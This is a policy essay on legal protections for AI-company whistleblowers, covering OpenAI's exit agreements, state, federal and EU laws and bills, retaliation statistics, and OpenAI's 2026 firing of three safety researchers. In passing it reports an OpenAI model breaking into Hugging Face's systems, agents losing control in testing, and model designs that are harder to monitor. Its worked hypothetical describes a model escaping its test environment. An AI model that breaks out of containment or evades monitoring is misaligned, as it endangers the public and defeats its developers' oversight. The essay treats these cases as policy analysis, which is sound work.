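A confidentiality agreement covers secret information, such as how a company trains its models, while a non-disparagement agreement can forbid criticism even when every fact in it is already public. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and departing employees had to promise not to reveal that it existed. If they refused to sign, the papers let the company cancel their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. These terms are harsher than ordinary severance, where a company offers extra money for a promise of silence and someone who declines keeps everything they had.

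Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in April 2024. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He said this was about 85% of his family's wealth.

A threat to cancel equity can work even if the company never carries it out. Suppose a departing employee with $2 million of equity thinks that refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement carries only a 10% chance of losing it. Refusing then has an expected cost of $200,000 and gains the employee only the freedom to criticise a former employer, so most people would probably sign.

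The news site Vox reported the terms on 17 May 2024. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known the papers included this threat. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity and carried Altman's signature, though he may have signed them without reading them closely. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not take back their equity and had released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. They still had to keep confidential information secret. Sayidali and her colleagues credit the press coverage for the change, since the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

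### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that outsiders don't, and have little obligation to share it. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

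1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding pay that someone has already earned.
2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets.
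4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the concern have failed.

OpenAI had only just stopped doing what the first principle forbids. The fourth would require much more of companies, because it would sometimes let employees publish secrets. Under the letter, staff should still try an adequate internal process first if one exists, but a company that rejects a complaint and the employee who made it will rarely agree on whether the process was adequate.

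In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede anyone from telling the agency about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who report concerns about AI, says that five senators wrote to Altman about the complaint and that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took any action.

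OpenAI's published Raising Concerns Policy prohibits retaliation and explains how employees can raise a problem. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it graded that had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Outsiders can check a published policy for loopholes, but the company can rewrite it at any time.

### Dangers that break no law

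The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has passed separate statutes for particular industries and offences, and most of them protect people who report a violation of the law. Most state laws do the same. An AI employee who reports evidence of fraud therefore has reasonable protection, but one who warns that a legal experiment could kill people may have none.

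A rule that protects only reports of lawbreaking works tolerably in banking, but it leaves AI employees with very little they can safely report, because few statutes regulate how companies build AI. One argument for the rule is that a judge can decide whether an employee had grounds to suspect fraud, which the law defines, but has no legal definition of a reckless training run. Another is that under a broader rule, a company might struggle to dismiss an incompetent engineer who kept predicting disasters.

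Federal government employees have had broader protection for decades. They can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even when nobody has broken a rule. Judges consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen, and how bad it would be. Teresa Chambers, the head of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the *Washington Post* in 2003 that her force was too small to keep the public safe. She said, for example, that a busy parkway often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four, and that accidents had increased. In 2011 the board that hears federal employees' appeals ordered the government to reinstate her.

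The standard is less demanding than it sounds, since Chambers didn't have to prove that anyone would die on a particular day. But it covers some AI warnings much more clearly than others. An engineer who says that next week's test has a faulty safeguard is describing a specific danger. A court might find the danger that AI may kill everyone by 2030 too remote or speculative to count, even though it is far worse.

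### Reporting a lawful danger through securities law

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, worked around the gap in 2021. She had copied thousands of pages of internal research, including findings that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Running a product with that effect was not obviously illegal, but misleading investors about it would have been. Her lawyers therefore filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, arguing that Facebook's public statements contradicted its research. Haugen also gave documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and testified to the Senate.

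According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, may protect employees of listed AI companies who report securities or shareholder fraud. This protection became more relevant in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic filed for share offerings.

Securities law is limited because it protects reports of deception, not reports of danger. If a company tells investors that its models can't escape and an engineer knows that they can, she has something to report. If the prospectus admits that the models might escape and cause a catastrophe, investors have been warned and she has little to report. The more candid a company is about a risk, the less securities law helps an employee who thinks the company should stop taking it.

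### How nuclear workers raise safety concerns

Since 1978 a federal statute has protected workers in the American nuclear industry, including contractors' employees. Its text deals mainly with violations, but the Labor Department and the courts have read it to cover workers who raise specific concerns about nuclear safety, even if they don't name the rule that was broken. Nuclear plants operate under licences with detailed safety conditions, so a worker who reports an unsafe valve is nearly always also reporting a breach of some requirement.

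AI developers in the United States have no comparable licence. Lawmakers could write safety duties for AI, so that more dangers become violations, or protect reports of danger directly. Congressman Suhas Subramanyam took an approach closer to the first in August 2026, seeking to add containment language to an AI bill after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). If the law required developers to contain their models, an engineer who reported an insecure test environment would be reporting a suspected violation.

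Some AI employees may have a little more protection than they realise, because a separate statute protects federal contractors' employees who tell certain officials about substantial and specific dangers. Many AI companies sell to the government, but it's uncertain how far a court would apply that statute to a danger unrelated to the contract.

### How the AI laws and bills differ

The table compares the main laws and proposals. All of them protect at least some reports of lawbreaking, so the third column shows only what else each one protects.

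| Law or proposal | Who can report | What counts besides clear lawbreaking | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and some colleagues |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
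| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and others | Conduct that defeats the purpose of the AI Act's rules | Internal channels, authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) | Current and former employees and contractors | Failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |
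| Great American AI Act (draft) | Current and former employees and contractors | Probably nothing | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |

### California's threshold

SB 53 was the first of these laws written for AI. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A model must also cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

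LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that employees can rarely predict the size of an unprecedented accident, so the threshold may deter them from reporting. Read literally, the threshold excludes a danger to 49 people, a model that a human criminal directs to attack a bank, however much money is lost, and a model that kills hundreds of people in separate incidents. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the example of an employee who reports that a chatbot is contributing to users' psychotic episodes. The employee would probably not meet California's threshold, but would be describing a substantial and specific danger to public health under the federal bill.

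The legislature changed both the threshold and who was protected while considering the bill. An early version required more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so the final law is broader on that point. But early drafts also covered contractors and board members, and a late amendment limited the protection for reporting catastrophic risks to certain safety staff, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

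It is unclear exactly who meets the definition. LawAI thinks that it could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The omission of contractors is a more serious problem, because AI companies often hire them for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

SB 53 is still useful to other employees. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and forbids them from making materially misleading statements about such risks. Any employee can report a suspected breach of these duties to the authorities. A detailed framework therefore gives staff more to report than a vague one, which gives companies an incentive to write vague ones. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes xAI's framework as bare-bones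 and finds no realistic way to demand a better one under the California law.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. Its most important new protection would cover private employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

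The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than reports of danger as such. In a paper also titled *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want to delete the quoted words. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

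Their worry is reasonable but somewhat overstated, because the bill also protects someone who "reasonably believes" that the conduct qualifies. An employee who was wrong about the company's response could still win. But the bill would be clearer without the wording about an appropriate response, which could lead to years of argument over what is appropriate when the danger is unfamiliar.

The bill also leaves out many outside evaluators. A researcher at an independent testing organisation may see that an AI company has hidden a bad result, but if the organisation cooperates with the company without payment, the researcher works for neither the company nor its contractor. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

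### The Great American AI Act

*The Great American AI Act* (2026) is a much wider proposal from the office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who negotiated it with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Its whistleblower section copies much of Grassley's bill but defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law. Bullock concludes that the section protects only people who report lawbreaking, and so adds little to existing state laws. This is strange because Obernolte is also the lead sponsor of the House version of Grassley's bill.

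The draft could be read more broadly because it also protects any "lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law on federal employees, one of which contains the substantial-and-specific-danger standard. A court could decide that Congress meant to extend that standard to AI companies, or that the reference does not protect private employees because those paragraphs cover government workers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office supports Bullock's narrower reading, since it mentions only people who report "a violation of federal AI law". Trahan's office has told him that it may be willing to fix the problem, which would take one plain sentence.

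The draft might even reduce protection in California. For three years, it would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. New York's whistleblower law would survive because it applies to every industry. But a court might set aside the safety duties in California's SB 53, which applies only to AI developers, and perhaps also its protection for reporting catastrophic risks. A safety engineer in San Francisco could then lose the right to report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, and the draft would provide no federal equivalent.

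### One engineer under each law

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company is preparing to test how well a new model can hack. She finds a flaw that might let the model out of its test environment and onto the internet. Her manager adds some monitoring, says the remaining risk is small, and goes ahead. No law forbids the test, but the engineer wants to tell the government.

California's general whistleblower law doesn't protect an employee who has no violation to report. SB 53 might, if containing models is part of her job. If she works on training instead, as Coxon did, she may not be covered. She must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic. The statute lists a model escaping control as one such danger, but she has to connect the escape to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

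Say an employee thinks there is a 5% chance that a flaw will let the model escape, and a 1% chance that an escape would cause $1 billion in damage. The combined probability is 1 in 2,000, and the expected loss is $500,000. Spending $100,000 to fix the flaw would be sensible, but a court might not consider a 1 in 2,000 chance "material". If the company's published framework promises to fix such flaws before testing, she could instead report a suspected breach of the framework, whatever her job and however small the likely damage.

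New York law would protect her more easily if she worked there. She would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific, not a particular job or a forecast of mass casualties. She would usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, and she has already made that effort. A company might argue that hacked computers don't endanger public health or safety, but this would be less convincing if the model could reach a hospital's computers.

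In the European Union, she would have to connect the flaw to the AI Act. That may not be hard, because the act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and an official code of practice lists loss of control as one of these risks. If she had reasonable grounds to think the company was breaching this duty, the directive could protect her even if she was mistaken. She could also go to the press if the authorities failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believed the public was in imminent danger. The directive works through the laws of the member states, so it would probably give little protection to a colleague the company fired in San Francisco.

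Grassley's bill, or his amendment to the defence bill, would probably cover her report. Because it mentions national security, she wouldn't have to show that a cyberattack threatens anyone's health. The company would say its extra monitoring was an appropriate response, and she would say she reasonably thought otherwise. If the flaw could also let an outsider obtain the model, she could avoid that argument by reporting it as a security vulnerability.

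The Great American AI Act would probably not protect her unless a court accepted the broader reading. Securities law would help her only if the company had misled investors about its safeguards.

None of the American whistleblower provisions in the table covers a post on X, so they wouldn't have covered Evan Hubinger or Samuel Marks for their posts agreeing with Coxon, even if everything in them was correct. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when reporting elsewhere has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

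### Remedies and current status

Protection only means that an employee has a claim if the company punishes her. The claim may fail, and the remedies vary widely.

| Law or proposal | What an employee could get | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Court orders against retaliation, and a lighter burden of proof | Signed in September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| New York | Reinstatement, lost pay, and punitive damages for deliberate retaliation | Current version in force since January 2022 |
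| EU directive | Compensation and interim relief under national law | In force, and due to cover AI Act breaches from August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Introduced in May 2025, not past that stage in June 2026 |
| Defence-bill amendment | Nearly the same as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed in June 2026, still pending in August |
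| Great American AI Act | The same main remedies as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Discussion draft published in June 2026 |

California can also fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, SB 53's threshold for a large developer, takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes. LawAI thinks a lawsuit by the employee could be a better deterrent, because she could claim damages. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not clearly providing for compensatory or punitive damages, and predicts further litigation over what an employee can recover.

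Double back pay may be less than an AI researcher loses by being fired, because much of a researcher's pay may be in shares. Suppose a company fires someone who earns a salary of $300,000 and was due to receive $1.5 million in shares over the next year. If she wins after a year and the court counts only her salary, double back pay comes to $600,000, a third of the $1.8 million she would have received by staying. Reinstatement or other damages might make up the difference, but Gitau and colleagues report that the case law on unvested equity is unsettled, and they want the bill to mention equity.

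Twenty-two organisations endorsed Grassley's federal bill in a letter to the Senate committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* still listed the bill only as introduced.

Obernolte and Trahan turned the audit and transparency part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

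### Trade secrets and national security

Companies have some good reasons to want secrecy. A precise account of how a model escaped could help someone else's model escape, and details of a company's security could help a foreign government steal its technology. An employee who revealed a better training method might let a rival catch up and make the race between companies worse.

Since 2016, American trade secret law has had an exception for whistleblowers, who may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This exception too leaves out warnings about lawful dangers. The engineer in the example suspects no violation, so she can't safely rely on it.

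This could weaken Grassley's bill, which protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. Under the bill, no contract can waive its protections, which should stop a company from using a confidentiality agreement against the engineer. But trade secret law applies even without such an agreement, so a company could still argue that her disclosure was unlawful. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the 2016 exception to confidential reports of substantial and specific dangers.

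Limiting who receives the details deals with much of the security problem. Federal employees, for example, aren't protected if they give classified information to a newspaper, but they can take it to an inspector general. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts reports by covered employees from public-records requests, so a rival can't get them that way.

Public disclosure is harder to justify when a report contains dangerous details, but delaying publication can reduce the harm. Computer security researchers who find a flaw often tell the software's maker privately and publish after about 90 days, by which time the maker should have fixed it. The EU directive similarly gives authorities three months, or six in complicated cases, before a whistleblower can generally go public. The exception for imminent danger matters because an engineer whose test starts tomorrow cannot wait three months.

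Employees can give many warnings without revealing secrets. The engineer could say that the model got out in 3 of 40 trial runs and that her manager went ahead anyway, without explaining how it got out or how the company had trained it. A company can fairly keep the method confidential to protect its trade secrets. That doesn't justify forbidding criticism for life, as OpenAI's exit papers did, because a non-disparagement agreement applies even to someone who reveals no secrets.

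## Whether protection from retaliation works

An employee whose report the law covers still has to show that her employer punished her for it. The employer has the emails and knows why its managers acted, so her chances of winning depend a good deal on what each side has to prove.

### The steps of a retaliation claim

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on retaliation are among the most favourable to employees in the United States. Senator Grassley's AI bill would use the same burdens of proof, and California uses similar ones.

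| What a claim turns on | Who must prove it | How strongly | A typical dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee made a protected report | Employee | More likely than not | Did she report the right kind of problem to the right person? |
| The employer knew of the report or suspected it | Employee | More likely than not | Had the manager who fired her heard about it? |
| The employer harmed her | Employee | More likely than not | Is a bad review or a move to another team serious enough? |
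| The report contributed to the harm | Employee | More likely than not | Was the timing a coincidence? |
| The employer would have done the same anyway | Employer | Clear and convincing evidence | Did her conduct already justify dismissal? |

An employee who has an 80% chance of proving each of the first four points, independently of the others, has only a 41% chance of proving them all. The points can also conflict. An anonymous report is the safest kind, but if the employer works out who sent it, the employee may struggle to prove that the employer knew. Harm short of dismissal is also harder to prove. When Roger Boisjoly complained that managers had cut him out of the work on the shuttle's joint, for example, Thiokol could have called this an ordinary change of duties.

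The last row matters most to an employee with an imperfect record. Suppose an engineer reports a danger and loses her job two weeks later, after also missing several deadlines. The evidence shows that her report played some part in the decision, but leaves a 60% chance that the company would have fired her over the deadlines alone. Under many other American employment laws, she would have to show that she would probably have kept her job if she had said nothing, and she would lose. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the company would have to show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Judges don't attach a number to that standard, but about 75% is a reasonable guess, so 60% probably isn't enough.

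A retaliation claim can take many years even when the rules favour the employee. Trevor Murray, a strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that colleagues were pressing him to slant his research, and the bank dismissed him in 2012. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017. An appeals court overturned the verdict because he hadn't proved that UBS intended to retaliate. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the law doesn't require such proof. The appeals court then threw out the verdict again over the wording of a jury instruction, and in February 2025, 13 years after Murray lost his job, it ordered a new trial.

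### How often employees win

*Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, is the best-known count of outcomes. It covers Sarbanes-Oxley decisions from the act's first three years. Employees first complain to the Labor Department, whose investigators decided 361 cases and found for the employee in 13 (3.6%). Either side can then ask for a hearing before one of the department's judges, where employees won 6 of the 93 cases Moberly counted (6.5%). At those rates, an employee prepared to go through both stages would have had about a 10% chance of winning at one of them.

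Many of these employees lost before anyone asked why they had been fired, because they had missed the filing deadline (90 days at first, 180 now), worked for a company that the act didn't cover, or reported a kind of misconduct that it didn't cover. Moberly also thought that officials read the act too narrowly and sometimes misapplied its burden of proof. Results were slow to improve. In 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* counted 17 findings for employees out of 1,273 complaints since 2002.

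More recent Labor Department figures, which cover more than 20 whistleblower laws, look similar. In a typical year, investigators formally upheld at most a few percent of the complaints they closed. Roughly a fifth ended in a settlement, and in most of the rest investigators dismissed the complaint or the employee withdrew it.

Companies tend to settle the claims they expect to lose, so a low success rate doesn't show that the law is failing. If 25 of 100 complaints are sound and companies settle 20 of those, employees will win only 5 of the remaining 80, or about 6%, even if investigators make no mistakes. Some people who lose were never retaliated against, but nobody can say how many without knowing the truth about each case independently of the decision.

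The success rate of retaliation claims affects deterrence, whatever explains the rate. If a company values a critic's silence at $5 million, she would have a 10% chance of winning a claim, and losing would cost the company $2 million, then firing her has an expected legal cost of only $200,000. Bad publicity could easily cost more than that, and may be the larger deterrent at a company that needs to recruit researchers who care about safety.

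### What happened to 30 well-known whistleblowers

Claims are also a poor guide to what happens to people who suffer retaliation and never file one. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, tried to trace what happens to whistleblowers more generally. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020, span 15 industries, and mostly come from the United States. They include David Lochridge, who warned OceanGate about its submersible. For each case, they spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

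Employers retaliated in 57% to 67% of the cases. This is a range because some information is missing, so 17 people certainly suffered retaliation and another 3 may have. The most common forms were harassment (27% to 37%) and unjust dismissal (20% to 30%), and at least four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43% to 57% of the people, made little or no difference to about a third, and helped at least five. One of those it helped was Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million from the settlement of her case and still works as a clean water activist.

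These percentages are less reliable than they look. The sample has only 30 cases, so even without bias, the result would be compatible with a true retaliation rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The lists also aren't a fair sample of all whistleblowers. Vicious retaliation can make a case famous, so the lists may contain too much of it. But the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it leaves out anyone whose employer frightened them into giving up. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

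The figure for anonymity is the least representative. Only four people (13%) sought it. All four obtained it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Beri and Baker point out that whistleblowers who stay anonymous are much less likely to end up on a list of notable ones.

The most useful finding may be what nearly stopped these people from reporting. At least 13 feared retaliation, at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 14 stood to lose friends or standing. Protection from retaliation addresses the first worry and at best part of the third. All 30 reported in the end, so we can't tell from this sample which worry stops the people who never report.

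Half of them first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually told someone outside it. A law that protects only internal reports may therefore not protect an employee who goes outside after her managers ignore her.

Beri and Baker recommend banning retaliation and, ideally, enforcing the ban without waiting for a complaint. They also want witness protection for people who receive violent threats, anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, and advice for people who are deciding whether to report. Their data show that whistleblowers need protection, but not that protection works, because they didn't compare protected whistleblowers with unprotected ones. Advice looks like the most cost-effective of these measures. Many of the employees in Moberly's study lost on technical grounds, and an hour with a lawyer beforehand might have helped some of them more than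 a larger award afterwards. People in this position also don't always think clearly. In a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers that Beri and Baker cite, half had stress-related health problems.

### More true reports and more false ones

In *Whistleblower protection: Theory and experimental evidence* (2020), the economists Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider compared protected and unprotected employees in an experiment. Participants played employers who could break the rules for profit, employees who could report them, and prosecutors who decided whether to investigate. Employers had a reason to fire unproductive employees, so when the law protected anyone who filed a report, an unproductive employee could save their job by filing a false one.

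When protection was easy to get, employees made more true reports but also more false ones. The prosecutors noticed this and became less willing to investigate. The problem was smaller when protection required employees to have facts supporting the accusation, rather than just claim to believe it.

A hypothetical example shows how protection could backfire. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies are breaking the rules. Without protection, employees report 30 of those 100, and 9 employees at honest companies make false reports, so 77% of the reports are true. With protection, employees report 60 of the 100, but there are also 54 false reports, so only 53% are true. A prosecutor who investigates only when a report is at least 60% likely to be true would investigate every report without protection but none with it, even though protection doubles the number of true reports.

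That depends on the prosecutor's threshold. At 10% or less, which would suit a report that an AI model can escape its test environment, the extra false reports would take some time to check but wouldn't keep the true ones from being investigated. The experiment also didn't damage anyone's reputation or career, and its false reports were deliberate lies by people trying to keep their jobs. An AI researcher who is wrong about a danger has more often made an honest mistake. A rule that protected only people who turned out to be right would deter many people whose warnings were worth checking.

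### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently.

The company gave only general reasons for the firings. In a 9 October statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, it said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing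 of safety team members* (2026) reported that the company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not describe it.

Each of the three has given a different account of what the company told them.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
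| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people supported this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

Korbak says he received his explanation verbally, not in writing. Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny being the source for a 1 September article in *The Information* about a design that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to such designs. They had also heard rumours about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but say OpenAI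 never raised it with them.

OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the company checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

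If they did pass on the design of an unreleased model, OpenAI had a serious reason to act, because even a strong law on AI whistleblowing would let it protect secrets of that kind. The company also had grounds to be nervous, since police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal. But OpenAI had let both METR and Redwood in for six days after the Hugging Face attack, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, so Redwood was not simply an outsider. A chat with Greenblatt could therefore have been a leak, part of work the company had approved, or a conversation about something else.

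Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three researchers, that Korbak's job involved dealing with METR, and that the stated issue is how the researchers handled information. Wang accepts that she opened the email. The public doesn't know what information the researchers shared, if any, who received it, which written rules applied at the time, or whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from other staff.

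*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) presents the episode as OpenAI breaking its word. OpenAI had promised to open itself to outside evaluators, most recently in a White House accord that its president signed two days earlier, and then reportedly fired people for sharing information with evaluators. The piece is advocacy by people who help AI whistleblowers speak out. Its complaint about how the dismissals look is fair, but it assumes that the researchers shared only what OpenAI had agreed to share, which is the main point in dispute.

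OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in January 2026, when it dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that she had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague. She denied the accusation, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised.

### The dismissals under the steps of proof

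The first step looks hardest for the researchers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, said that California law protects reports to the government or within a company, but not reports to private third parties. He knew of no law that covers sharing information with an outside safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He wrote this before the three published their letter, and said he had no firm opinion on whether the firings were right.

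Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. That would not count against him, because California's general whistleblower law can protect a report even when making it is part of the employee's job. But METR would still not be a government agency. A lawyer might argue that METR was in effect part of OpenAI's own investigation, since OpenAI had brought it in, but that would be a novel argument.

A more conventional claim would rest on something the three had told their managers. Safety staff like them are the people most likely to qualify for protection under California's SB 53 for reporting a catastrophic risk internally. Korbak had worked on why OpenAI's newest models were becoming harder to monitor, and someone in that position may well have told a manager that the trend was dangerous. But writing up a research finding may not count as reporting a danger, and none of the three has publicly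 attributed the dismissals to a particular internal report. Their letter can't be that report, because they sent it after OpenAI fired them.

Nobody would dispute that being fired harmed the researchers. They could easily show that whoever decided to fire them knew about the conversations with METR, but knowledge of anything else they reported might be disputed. If the protected report was a memo to one manager, they would have to show that the person who decided to fire them knew or suspected that it existed.

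The three would have quite different cases on causation. If a court believed Korbak and Balesni's account of what they were told, and treated their conversations with outsiders as protected, OpenAI would have more or less admitted the connection. Wang says the company gave her a reason unrelated to any report, so she would need evidence that the email was an excuse, such as other employees having opened a message by mistake and kept their jobs. A California rule in force since 2024 might give all three some help. It initially presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected reports, so it would again depend on there being such a report.

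If they got that far, OpenAI would have to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired each of them anyway. The company would need to identify the rule each person broke, prove what they disclosed, and give some sign that it treats people who have nothing to do with safety the same way. A general reference to a "thorough investigation" wouldn't be enough. If the disappearing messages contained a leak, the company may no longer be able to prove it. A court might also hold the missing messages against the people who set them to disappear, although plenty of people use that setting for ordinary privacy.

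### Inquiries since the dismissals

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions about the dismissals and OpenAI's security incidents. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", though no one outside OpenAI can yet establish whether that description is right. They asked for answers by 13 November, but a letter from members of the minority party can't compel a reply, and none is publicly known.

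California's attorney general has more power and has sued OpenAI, but over the cyber incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, neither of which deals with retaliation. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The case could force OpenAI to hand over internal documents relevant to the dismissals.

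None of the three researchers is known to have filed a retaliation claim. This is only weak evidence that they lack a good one, because employees in California generally have up to three years to sue under the state's main whistleblower law.

Their former colleagues have to decide whether to speak long before then. Korbak said that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, and everyone at OpenAI could learn that within days. Korbak and colleagues, who no longer work there, wrote that the dismissals had made people afraid to speak, though nobody has measured this. If they are right, even a court victory in 2030 would come too late for a warning that somebody decided not to give in 2026. Clear written rules would help sooner, and the three asked OpenAI to say exactly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If OpenAI did fire them for breaking its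 rules, it should find this request easy to grant.

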